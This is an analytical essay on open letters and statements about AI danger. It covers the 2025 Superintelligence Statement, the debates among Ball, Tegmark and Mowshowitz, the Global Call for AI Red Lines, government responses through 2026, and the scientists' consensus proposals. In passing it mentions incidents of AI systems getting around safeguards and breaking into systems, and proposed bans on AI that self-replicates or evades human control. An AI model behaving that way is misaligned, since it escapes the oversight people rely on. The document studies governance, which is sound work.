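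Nate Soares also wants people to speak plainly, but he focuses more on how they say it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He argues that listeners are good at noticing shame, so a speaker who sounds embarrassed about the danger encourages them to treat it as embarrassing. People can follow this advice and still sign a modest text, as Soares did with the pause letter. He also signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, but made clear that he would have written a different one.

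Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, was more worried about how opponents would react. In October 2025, during a discussion of several AI bills, he warned of negative polarisation, in which people reject an idea because they dislike its supporters. If voters see AI safety as the other side's cause, even a modest bill can fail. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz called the warning a public service. But he thought some people were deliberately stirring up this reaction and then blaming those who had spoken about the danger. He rejected the idea that everyone else should therefore keep quiet and "only work on the margin".

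The protest research does not settle whether Ball or Mowshowitz is right. Ball could cite the hostile comments at right-leaning German outlets, while Mowshowitz could cite Simpson and colleagues, who found that radical tactics helped the moderate group about equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. A far-reaching demand can also draw support from both parties. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who served in senior posts under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, both signed the superintelligence statement.

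### Why letters differ from protests

Moderates can benefit from a radical flank only if the public can tell the two apart. That is fairly easy when one group blocks a motorway and another collects donations, but much harder with open letters on AI, because the same people and organisations often organise or sign both the mild ones and the demanding ones. The Future of Life Institute organised the uncontroversial letter of January 2015, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter and the one-sentence statement within months of each other.

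Opponents can further blur the difference between moderate and far-reaching demands. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it would have left ordinary AI alone. Simpson and colleagues warned that this kind of tactic could cancel the benefit to moderates or even harm them. Moderate organisers can respond by stating how their demand differs, but they may then have to criticise their own signers.

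The people a letter most needs to persuade may also react differently from the participants in these experiments, who were members of the public giving their first impressions of groups they had never heard of. A legislator's staff may read two proposals side by side and find the milder one more attractive, but no experiment described here tested that. If Overton's model is right, the legislator would still check what voters think before supporting either.

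Organisers therefore have good reason to publish a far-reaching demand that they believe in and want to persuade people of, but little reason to publish one just to make another demand look moderate. Someone who calls for a ban as a bargaining position, when she really wants an audit requirement, also misleads the public by exaggerating her demand. Leahy and Alfour criticised people for the opposite fault, understating what they wanted. Yudkowsky avoided both faults in his article by writing that a six-month pause would be an improvement but not enough.

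## Can people call for a ban before agreeing on what it covers?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is far shorter than its pause letter but asks for much more. The text people signed contains only a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

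In a preamble, the organisers described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They listed worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. Their stated aim was to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Opposing a rush is milder than demanding a prohibition, so a reader could accept the preamble but not the sentence below it.

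The organisers did not say who would enforce the prohibition, which research counts as developing superintelligence, or how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in.

### Who signed, and what they thought they were signing

More than 15,000 people had signed by 22 October, according to the Future of Life Institute. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000 and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They ranged from Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. Other signers included Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; an adviser to the Pope on AI; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. None of the heads of the leading American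 AI companies signed, but the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did, according to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Max Tegmark, who had talked to many of the early signers, described their motives in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025. Mullen thought that losing control of AI would threaten national security, since it makes little difference whether a foreign power or a superintelligence overthrows the government. Bannon feared that American workers would end up living on handouts. Religious leaders were concerned about human dignity, and some wondered why they should support atheists who wanted to build a new god. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained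 about AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, both of which a system could do without being superintelligent.

The signers also disagreed about what they were asking for. Tegmark said in the release that "experts want to ban it", while Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", but Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". If scientists agreed that it was safe, Bengio would presumably be willing to go ahead over Moore's objections.

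Other signers interpreted the statement in other ways. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who had not joined earlier calls for a pause explained why they had signed this one, which they also called a pause. A commenter on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* signed but also wanted to prohibit human-level general AI, because a company could turn it into superintelligence by adding hardware. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post and also signed, thought the statement ruled out only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence for years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

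### Agreement without shared reasons or shared details

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, they can agree to protect an endangered species even if some value nature for its own sake and others hope to find new medicines. The article is mainly about judges who have to decide cases together although they disagree about philosophy. Sunstein thought that leaving the reasons unsettled saved time, reduced conflict and let people show respect for one another's deepest beliefs.

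Sunstein treated agreement on a principle as a separate case, and called it incompletely specified when people disagree about what the principle covers. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people disagree bitterly about whether abortion is murder. People who write constitutions depend on such agreements, which let them all support equality or free speech and leave courts to work out what these principles require.

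The superintelligence statement is incomplete in both ways. Mullen and the religious leaders support a prohibition for different reasons, and Russell and Moore disagree about what it would prohibit and for how long. This leaves less common ground than in either of Sunstein's cases. People who protect a species for different reasons at least agree on what to do. The signers agree that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, which is substantive but far too general to serve as a law.

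Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, often competed with those worried about far more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups could work together on particular policies they both wanted, while keeping their different reasons. Their proposal is closer to the endangered species example than to the superintelligence statement, because they wanted the groups to choose a policy first.

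In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that leaders often do well to state goals vaguely, because members can then support the same goal while interpreting it in their own ways. He called this "unified diversity". An organisation with vague goals can also change course without appearing to abandon them.

All of them conceded that incomplete agreement has drawbacks. Sunstein acknowledged that people who agree on a result may all be wrong, and that decisions made without a common theory may be inconsistent. Stix and Maas accepted that such cooperation may be temporary, since the underlying disagreement remains. Eisenberg admitted that vague language lets leaders deny responsibility later and helps those who already have power keep it. He also noted that listeners fill the gaps according to what they think of the speaker.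 This may help explain why Bannon's admirers and Rice's could both trust the same sentence, and why Sriram Krishnan, who distrusted the people who wrote it, read it as a call to stop AI altogether.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". If governments enacted the prohibition, he reasoned, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone could lift it. Ball thought they could do this only by building a superintelligence, or large parts of one, and testing it under controlled conditions. Because the law would forbid everyone else to try, governments would have to create what he called a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work.

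That institution would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and it would answer to governments, which already control armies and police forces. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. He also doubted that enough countries would cooperate to make a ban work.

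Ball's argument depends on somebody wanting to lift the prohibition. Moore doesn't need a special laboratory, because he doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence. Bengio does want it built eventually, but researchers might learn a great deal about safety from weaker systems first. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that countries already ban unsafe technologies without putting all the power in one place. Still, Ball had found a real gap, because the organisers required a scientific consensus without explaining how scientists could gather the evidence for it while the prohibition was in force.

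Scott Alexander answered that a group can first state a value, so that everyone knows how many people share it, and then work out a plan. He doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that if Ball and Krishnan opposed any prohibition, they were in effect proposing to build superintelligence soon after it became possible, which would not feel nice to sign either.

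Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The promise to lift the ban once the technology was "proven safe" troubled him, because he could not see how existing research could continue. His paraphrase was stricter than the text, which requires a consensus among scientists rather than proof. But his preference for a permanent ban is understandable, since it would not require authorising anyone to build the technology.

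Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised. He imagined that the organisers had added the conditions as a compromise to make the text "more appealing to people like you". Mowshowitz agreed that most people would read them that way, and suspected that Ball would also have objected to a permanent ban, with different arguments.

### Tegmark's comparison with child protection laws

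Tegmark defended the lack of definitions, calling the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He said campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". In the debate with Ball, he gave the example of child pornography, where experts decided on age limits and other details once most people wanted some kind of ban. He hoped the statement would create the same political will, after which "brilliant policymakers like you" could find the right language.

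Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. He and Tegmark also disagreed about what superintelligence is. Mowshowitz agreed that child labour laws are easier to implement but wasn't sure this mattered, because the principle seemed the same to him.

A campaigner against child labour who could not say whether a 15-year-old should work on a farm could still point to a seven-year-old in a coal mine, and her opponents knew what she meant. Ball and Tegmark disagree about a much less marginal case. In Shapira's debate, Ball described a future AI system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences including AI research, and surpassed every human at programming and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous.

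The statement probably would not prohibit Ball's system under the preamble's definition if humans remained better at some important tasks. But in the press release, Hardin defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and Ball's system might meet that definition. The institute's two definitions could therefore lead to different conclusions about a system that one of the statement's main critics would like to see.

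Tegmark told Ball that a law need not define superintelligence. He suggested that governments could instead list the harms they would not accept, and a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. A company might have to show, for instance, that its model would not help terrorists make biological weapons, or that people could keep it under control. Tegmark compared this with nuclear power, where he said the law requires a company to calculate that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely but lets it choose the reactor design.

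Ball observed that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and noted in his closing remarks that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. He also objected to licensing. Aviation regulators check claims about an aeroplane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the aeroplane will never crash. Ball didn't know what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything.

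### How different reasons could lead to different rules

Ball thought many of the signers had vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and he predicted that these worries would shape whatever regulator they created. He asked listeners to imagine the nine Supreme Court justices voting on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. He thought they would all vote no, and the company could release it. He then imagined a board of union representatives and other interested parties deciding whether the same model might eliminate jobs or do some other harm. That board might well block a model that Ball considered good for society.

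Tegmark replied "I totally agree" and described the signers' many different motives. He treated whether AI should have any safety standards as a separate question from what they should contain. He said he would be very happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

This exchange shows how the two kinds of incomplete agreement can interact. Different reasons do little harm once people have agreed on an act, as with the endangered species. But the signers have left the act open, and people who want to protect jobs will fill in the details differently from people who want to prevent extinction. Tegmark's single requirement, for example, would suit Mullen well but do nothing for Bannon's workers.

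A signer who shares Tegmark's goal may still object to his method. Labenz signed because he opposed a rush to superintelligence, and he was glad to help make that opposition common knowledge. But he said on Cognitive Revolution that he didn't love the idea of a regulator like the FDA, because he believes patients should be free to try unapproved medicines that might save their lives. He would hold his nose and "go for it" if there were nothing better. He thought Tegmark's reliance on the FDA as a model supported Ball's point that turning the statement into good policy would be hard.

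Ball said he would have been open to a statement that "we need to investigate", or that companies should offer guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the specifics. A weaker text like this might have won the organisers the support of a former White House adviser, but it would have lost the word "prohibition", which distinguished the 2025 statement from the 2023 one.

### Why some sympathetic people refused

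The OpenAI researcher who encouraged colleagues to sign if they wished declined to sign because the statement was vague and hard to put into practice. The researcher saw no agreed definition of superintelligence and no agreed way to tell work on it from work on AI in general. The researcher wanted thoughtful regulation but thought laws based on this statement would probably make things worse. One worry was that a ban might drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, when safety depended on openness.

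The 2023 signer who declined to sign again only because of the words "strong public buy-in" had come to distrust direct democracy after decades in California, where voters decide many questions by referendum. The signer also cited Brexit as a warning. When someone pointed out that the statement didn't require a vote, the signer replied that a vote or a poll was the most likely way to find out what people wanted. The institute had published a poll alongside the statement. The signer valued public input but believed that free speech, immigration and free markets had survived partly because elites defended them against popular opinion.

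The organisers therefore lost a willing supporter over one condition, and the other gave Ball his main argument. Leaving out both would have lost supporters too. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a forum post co-written by a user called Ishual, responds to AI safety researchers who supported a ban but would not sign a separate one-sentence text in favour of it. Some of them refused because the text had no mechanism for lifting the ban, or because they thought it meant a permanent one. The post replies that any ban can end once scientists and the public support ending it. Those are nearly the same two conditions the Future of Life Institute wrote into its statement.

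Other researchers disliked an ambiguous term or wanted the text to mention their own concern. The organisers of the one-sentence text could not easily make these changes, because after any change they would have to ask everyone who had already signed whether they still agreed. Lucius Bushnaq's phrase "some form of global ban or pause" leaves open how long development should stop. One commenter argued that this ambiguity makes the meaning clearer, because "ban" shows that the pause could last indefinitely and "pause" shows that the ban could end.

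A different commenter blamed the method, arguing that organisers should ask the researchers they want what they would sign before writing the text. Someone who had circulated the superintelligence statement in secret before its release replied that its organisers had secured some of the major names before the text reached him. This approach can prevent embarrassing refusals by important people, but everyone approached later has to accept the sentence as written or decline to sign.

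Ishual also reported a drawback of the 2023 statement's ambiguity. A policymaker had remarked that readers could take the statement to mean that experts wanted more funding for their own research. The word "prohibition" rules out that reading.

### Tegmark's two camps

Consensus statements usually help people overlook their differences, but Tegmark also wanted this one to reveal a difference. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), he argued that people concerned about AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks somebody will build it anyway, so it should be a careful company or country. Camp B does not want anyone to race. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 statement, and Tegmark thought the new text "conveniently separates" them.

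Most people Tegmark met, including senior decision-makers, assumed that one was either for AI or against it. He wanted them to see that a person could be enthusiastic about AI tools for medicine or science and still oppose superintelligence. He also associated Camp A with voluntary commitments by companies and Camp B with binding safety standards, so a politician who consulted "AI safety experts" without knowing the difference could get contradictory advice. One supporter welcomed the article and the new statement because they were breaking up an alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who did not.

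Several commenters thought Tegmark was deepening the division he described. They accepted that the disagreement was important but objected to his asking readers, in the title, to choose a side. One argued that two incompatible strategies don't imply two groups. He saw "a bunch of confused humans in a complex domain" who might still change their minds, but would find this harder once they identified with a camp. Another favoured international coordination but also wanted safety research in case coordination failed, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. This view did not clearly fit either of Tegmark's camps.

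The fears about polarisation had some basis. Someone reposted the article as *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. The poster put most of that movement in Camp A, said its money and influence were "on the wrong side of history", and gave this as the reason they no longer really considered themselves an effective altruist.

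The statement also does not sort people reliably into the two camps. The Californian who disliked referendums supported a prohibition until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, which sounds like Camp B, but did not sign. The leaders of Camp A do not always sound like racers, either. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* notes that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and that Dario Amodei wished for more time. It concludes that these remarks differ little from the statement. The organisers would have needed a more precise sentence to divide the camps cleanly, but that would have broken up the coalition.

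### When ambiguity only postpones a conflict

Alexander asked Ball whether even a bad version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing. That question is also a good test of the coalition. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty want to license developers, thirty want a temporary halt, thirty want a permanent ban, and ten want no restrictions. The ninety who want some restriction could all sign a call for a prohibition. If each of them prefers any of the three measures to no law, whichever one reaches a vote will pass by 90 to 10. If each would rather have no law than a measure other than their first choice, every bill will fail by 70 to 30, even though 90% of the members signed. The statement and the members' first choices are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which other measures the signers would accept.

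Labenz would settle for an FDA-style regulator he dislikes. The commenter who also wanted to prohibit human-level AI had already settled for less by signing. If most signers are like these two, the vague wording gives the coalition time to grow and does little harm. But the OpenAI researcher thought a prohibition would be worse than none, and a signer who reached the same conclusion while legislators were drafting the law would become an opponent.

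Whether people can agree also depends on which decision comes first. Russell, Moore and Mullen could all accept a rule that no company may release a system without showing that people can control it, even if they want different things afterwards. They could put off their disagreement about whether to build superintelligence eventually, and might never have to resolve it. But suppose governments first had to decide whether to authorise a laboratory to build a superintelligence for safety tests, as Ball predicted. Signers who wanted to proceed carefully might vote for it, while those who considered superintelligence immoral would have to vote against it.

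Constitutions can stay vague for centuries because courts have the authority to interpret them, but nobody has that authority over an open letter. When Tegmark says the statement could lead to an agency like the FDA and Russell says it is not a ban, each speaks only for himself, and tens of thousands of other signers are free to disagree.

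## Why call for an international agreement without stating its content?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves governments to decide what its text would mean in practice. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement appeared. Most of the text describes dangers. Its one request is that governments reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and make the red lines operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

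The signers of the red lines call made a procedural demand for an international agreement by December 2026, without specifying its contents. A statement that only calls AI risk a priority gives a foreign minister nothing to schedule. A minister who takes the red lines call seriously needs negotiators, a mandate and something to sign by the deadline. The date also lets journalists know when to check for results, as the pause letter's six months did. In July 2026, AI company employees also left much of the content open when they asked Washington for ways to slow AI later.

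### Ten examples that nobody signed

In a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on their website, the organisers suggest ten possible red lines. Six are about how people use AI. They would forbid:

- letting AI decide on nuclear launches
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- systems that pose as human
- sexual abuse images of children and hidden manipulation of minors
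- superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations

The other four are about the systems themselves and would rule out AI that can disrupt critical infrastructure, help make weapons of mass destruction, copy or improve itself without permission, or keep running after people have lost control of it. The organisers endorse none of the ten and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

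Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps charities use AI, described the call in much the same way in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. His examples match eight of the ten in the FAQ, all but those on children and persuasion, which the organisers seem to have added later. They could do so without consulting anyone because the signers had endorsed only the call, not the FAQ.

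### Why the organisers did not fix a list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's leaders, wrote on LessWrong that putting a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The difficulty lay partly with the signers, but his own core team was also unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some versions they considered would have done more harm than good. They could have borrowed from the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024, which they credit for their self-replication example, but they preferred to leave the exact wording to negotiators.

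Drafting a red line is hard even for people who agree on the danger. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how the drafting might work. Policymakers and experts first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour. They then work through the cases in between until little doubt remains. They must finish this before a regulator can require developers to prove that their systems do not cross the line.

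The article uses a ban on power-seeking AI as its example of a rule that is hard to define. A system that requests more computing power to finish a harmless task is gaining power in some sense, and a badly worded rule would forbid it. A ban on self-replication is supposed to be easier to define because it covers identifiable actions. Yet one LessWrong commenter pointed out that some ordinary optimisation programs work by copying parts of themselves, and another saw no obvious point at which a model's gradually improving ability to replicate becomes forbidden. An open letter is a poor place to settle such definitions if even the easier one is this contested.

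The organisers also left out the word "extinction". In the comments on their launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, they explained that most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed if it had been included. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they considered a step towards most of the worst outcomes and easier for policymakers to understand. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had used the word "extinction" but did not make a specific policy demand.

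Even so, the work took far longer than the team expected. Some members had thought they could finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), cited more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The website now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations.

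The list of signatories suggests that leaving the content open worked as intended. It includes both PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops large models. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the head of Reporters Without Borders also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The short text mentions pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, unemployment and loss of control, so each of them could find a familiar worry in it. PauseAI and Z.ai would probably have struggled to agree on a single prohibition that affected Z.ai's main work.

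Governments may also like a call that leaves the terms open. One commenter thought it showed respect for the negotiators, who would get to discuss where to set the lines. Diplomats may also defend a rule more readily at home if they drafted it themselves than if campaigners wrote it, although nobody has tested this for AI.

### A treaty letter that named its tools

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, a group of researchers and campaigners published an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. They suggested that the treaty include four components: limits on the computing power used to train any one model, which governments would lower as algorithms improved; a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics; shared access to models considered safe; and a commission to monitor compliance. They gave no figures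 for the limits, so the letter falls between a procedural demand and a substantive one.

A limit on computing power makes sense to someone who thinks the danger grows with the size of the model. But small models can produce disinformation too, so the limit offers much less to someone like Ressa, who warned of "epistemic chaos" when the red lines call came out.

The 2023 letter described a treaty with a limit on training and a monitoring commission, so if governments signed one with neither, anyone could see that the organisers had not got what they asked for. The red lines organisers can complain if an agreement has no enforcement, but they cannot object that a particular prohibition is missing, since they endorsed none.

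### How governments could comply with very little

The critic who saw no threshold for self-replication told Segerie that the call was close to asking governments to "govern AI well" by the end of 2026. He made up three more red lines: no AI that threatens many jobs, none that communicates anything inaccurate, and none that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies but could not see how they differed from the examples in the FAQ. He also expected trouble later, when signers discovered they had endorsed very different things.

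Segerie answered that the call is much narrower than that. It is for an international agreement instead of a local law, and for prohibitions instead of a promise to run tests. He accepted that the boundaries were blurry but did not think this invalidated the call. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose a maximum probability of disaster, and although they could have chosen one ten times higher or lower, he cared that they have a threshold at all.

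Segerie is right that the organisers specified the form of the agreement in some detail, but the critic's objection is about its content. Segerie had already faced this problem himself. When a representative at the UN Security Council proposed ensuring that AI never makes prohibited weapons easier to acquire, Segerie had to explain that this was not the red line his campaign had been advocating. He agreed that some red lines are "pretty useless" and that others might do harm. But a government that adopted a useless one could still claim to have answered the call.

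Leaving the content open postpones the loss of support that extra clauses cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 governments must agree unanimously and each has an independent 10% chance of rejecting any proposed line. Each line then has about a 12% chance of surviving (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so ten proposed lines would shrink to roughly one. Governments' objections cluster, as signers' objections do, so the real loss would be smaller, but the surviving lines would still tend to be those that constrain governments least. The organisers' FAQ presents this as a strength, calling red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The organisers also say that the United States and China already agree that humans should control nuclear weapons. A treaty that only repeated this would be about red lines, and could be on time, but would not change what either country does.

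The demand for enforcement is the main protection against such a result. A commenter on the launch post objected to the organisers' use of the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because the treaty had no means of verification and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had mentioned verification and enforcement for that reason. There are better precedents, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

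A smaller group of willing countries could avoid the vetoes. The FAQ cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which many states agreed to even though the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is less encouraging for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Countries could reduce the number of landmines by giving up their own, but a country with no frontier AI company has little to give up. It could still restrict which models companies may sell on its market.

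### Where the call stands in December 2026

The organisers hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would set out a fuller list in Geneva in July. By the end of December, they wanted governments either to start work on a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or to issue a joint ministerial statement launching them. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would only have been about to negotiate by then. The signed text demands much more, namely working rules with robust enforcement by the same date.

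The plan has not gone well. In their account of progress up to mid-2026, the organisers mention a workshop they held in Delhi during the summit, but no red lines that states endorsed there. They had met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. They report that the same six dangers, from loss of control to the safety of children, came up "independently" there. But the campaign convened the workshops and its FAQ covers all six dangers, so this is weak evidence that governments are converging.

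António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the Geneva dialogue on 6 July by calling for worldwide controls on AI, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Two months later, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

Governments did more on 21 September, when the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Unlike a red line, which is supposed to be a prohibition, a threshold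 would only lead to a meeting when crossed. The leaders had received something close to a procedural demand and responded with a weaker one that had no deadline. They cited recent incidents in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real-world systems, so the red lines campaign may have had little to do with the appeal.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signers set no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Segerie's own organisation, the French Center for AI Safety,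 complained that the declaration was too weak.

Two weeks later Guterres co-hosted an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged states there to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) described this as a call to "begin discussions". The summit's declaration called mainly for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

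None of these texts meets the demand in the red lines call, because none combines international prohibitions with a way to enforce them. They also fall short of the easier goal in the FAQ. The September appeal comes closest, as a joint statement by willing states, but its signers proposed exploring an institution and did not launch treaty negotiations. The General Assembly could still take up a resolution before the end of December, which would satisfy the FAQ but not the call that people signed.

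The organisers may not regard this as a complete failure. Soon after the launch, Segerie counted 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates asking for global AI regulation, and thought this "already pretty good" even if governments never adopted the policy. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a priority statement could also have aimed for this kind of attention. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the new target he has set for November 2027.

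## How do leading scientists agree on detailed policies?

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* left the content of an agreement to governments, but since October 2023 other groups of scientists have published their own spending targets, prohibitions and rules for testing AI models. Several of these scientists had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement a few months earlier. Most of the detailed texts have only a few dozen names each, while the public letters have hundreds or thousands.

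### A plan by 25 authors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "comprehensive plan" for companies and governments. The first version came out a week before the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, and the journal *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, just before the second summit, in Seoul. The 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They also include David Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence statement of 2023. Four of the 25 worked at Chinese universities.

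Their most precise demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

They also wanted governments to have expert, well-funded regulators that could act quickly. These regulators would protect whistleblowers, register the most capable models and monitor the use of supercomputers. They would make companies let outside auditors examine and retrain a model from the start of its development. Like aircraft makers, companies would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep the risk acceptable. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to require licences or halt development.

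The programme is detailed, but its only firm number is a third of the budget. It leaves regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable and which capabilities are worrying enough to justify a halt.

To accommodate readers who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, they also recommended rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Someone who expects such systems in 2027 and someone who expects them in 2060 can both accept such a rule, because the second person thinks it will go unused for decades. Safety cases work similarly, since a company can easily show that a weak system is safe. Until governments had written the rules, companies would publish "if-then" commitments stating what they would do if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

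It is hard to detect when the "if" condition has been met. The authors admitted that available tests could sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out, so decisions based on them needed large safety margins. That brings back part of the disagreement, because people who expect disaster soon will want larger margins than people who don't.

The main demands changed little between the two versions. *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* (Mukherjee, 2023) reported the one-third target when the first version came out, and Common Dreams quoted an early wording that already included if-then commitments. The description of the danger did change. In the early wording, AI systems "could threaten with or use" autonomous or biological weapons, while in *Science* they could "autonomously deploy" them. The early wording also listed AI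 development among the activities that people were already automating. The *Science* version dropped it from that sentence, but Bengio and Hinton helped write a paper on the subject two years later.

The University of Oxford (2024) announced the article as an "expert consensus paper", and co-author Philip Torr said it was time to move on from vague proposals. But the consensus was among the paper's 25 authors, who wrote in their abstract that there was "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

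### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao and Stuart Russell were meanwhile working on a second detailed text. They and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 for the first of five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The research nonprofit FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

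The Ditchley signers asked governments to register models above a certain capability, including copies of open-source models, and to require independent audits (IDAIS, 2023). They also called for "clear red lines" but did not specify them. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy.

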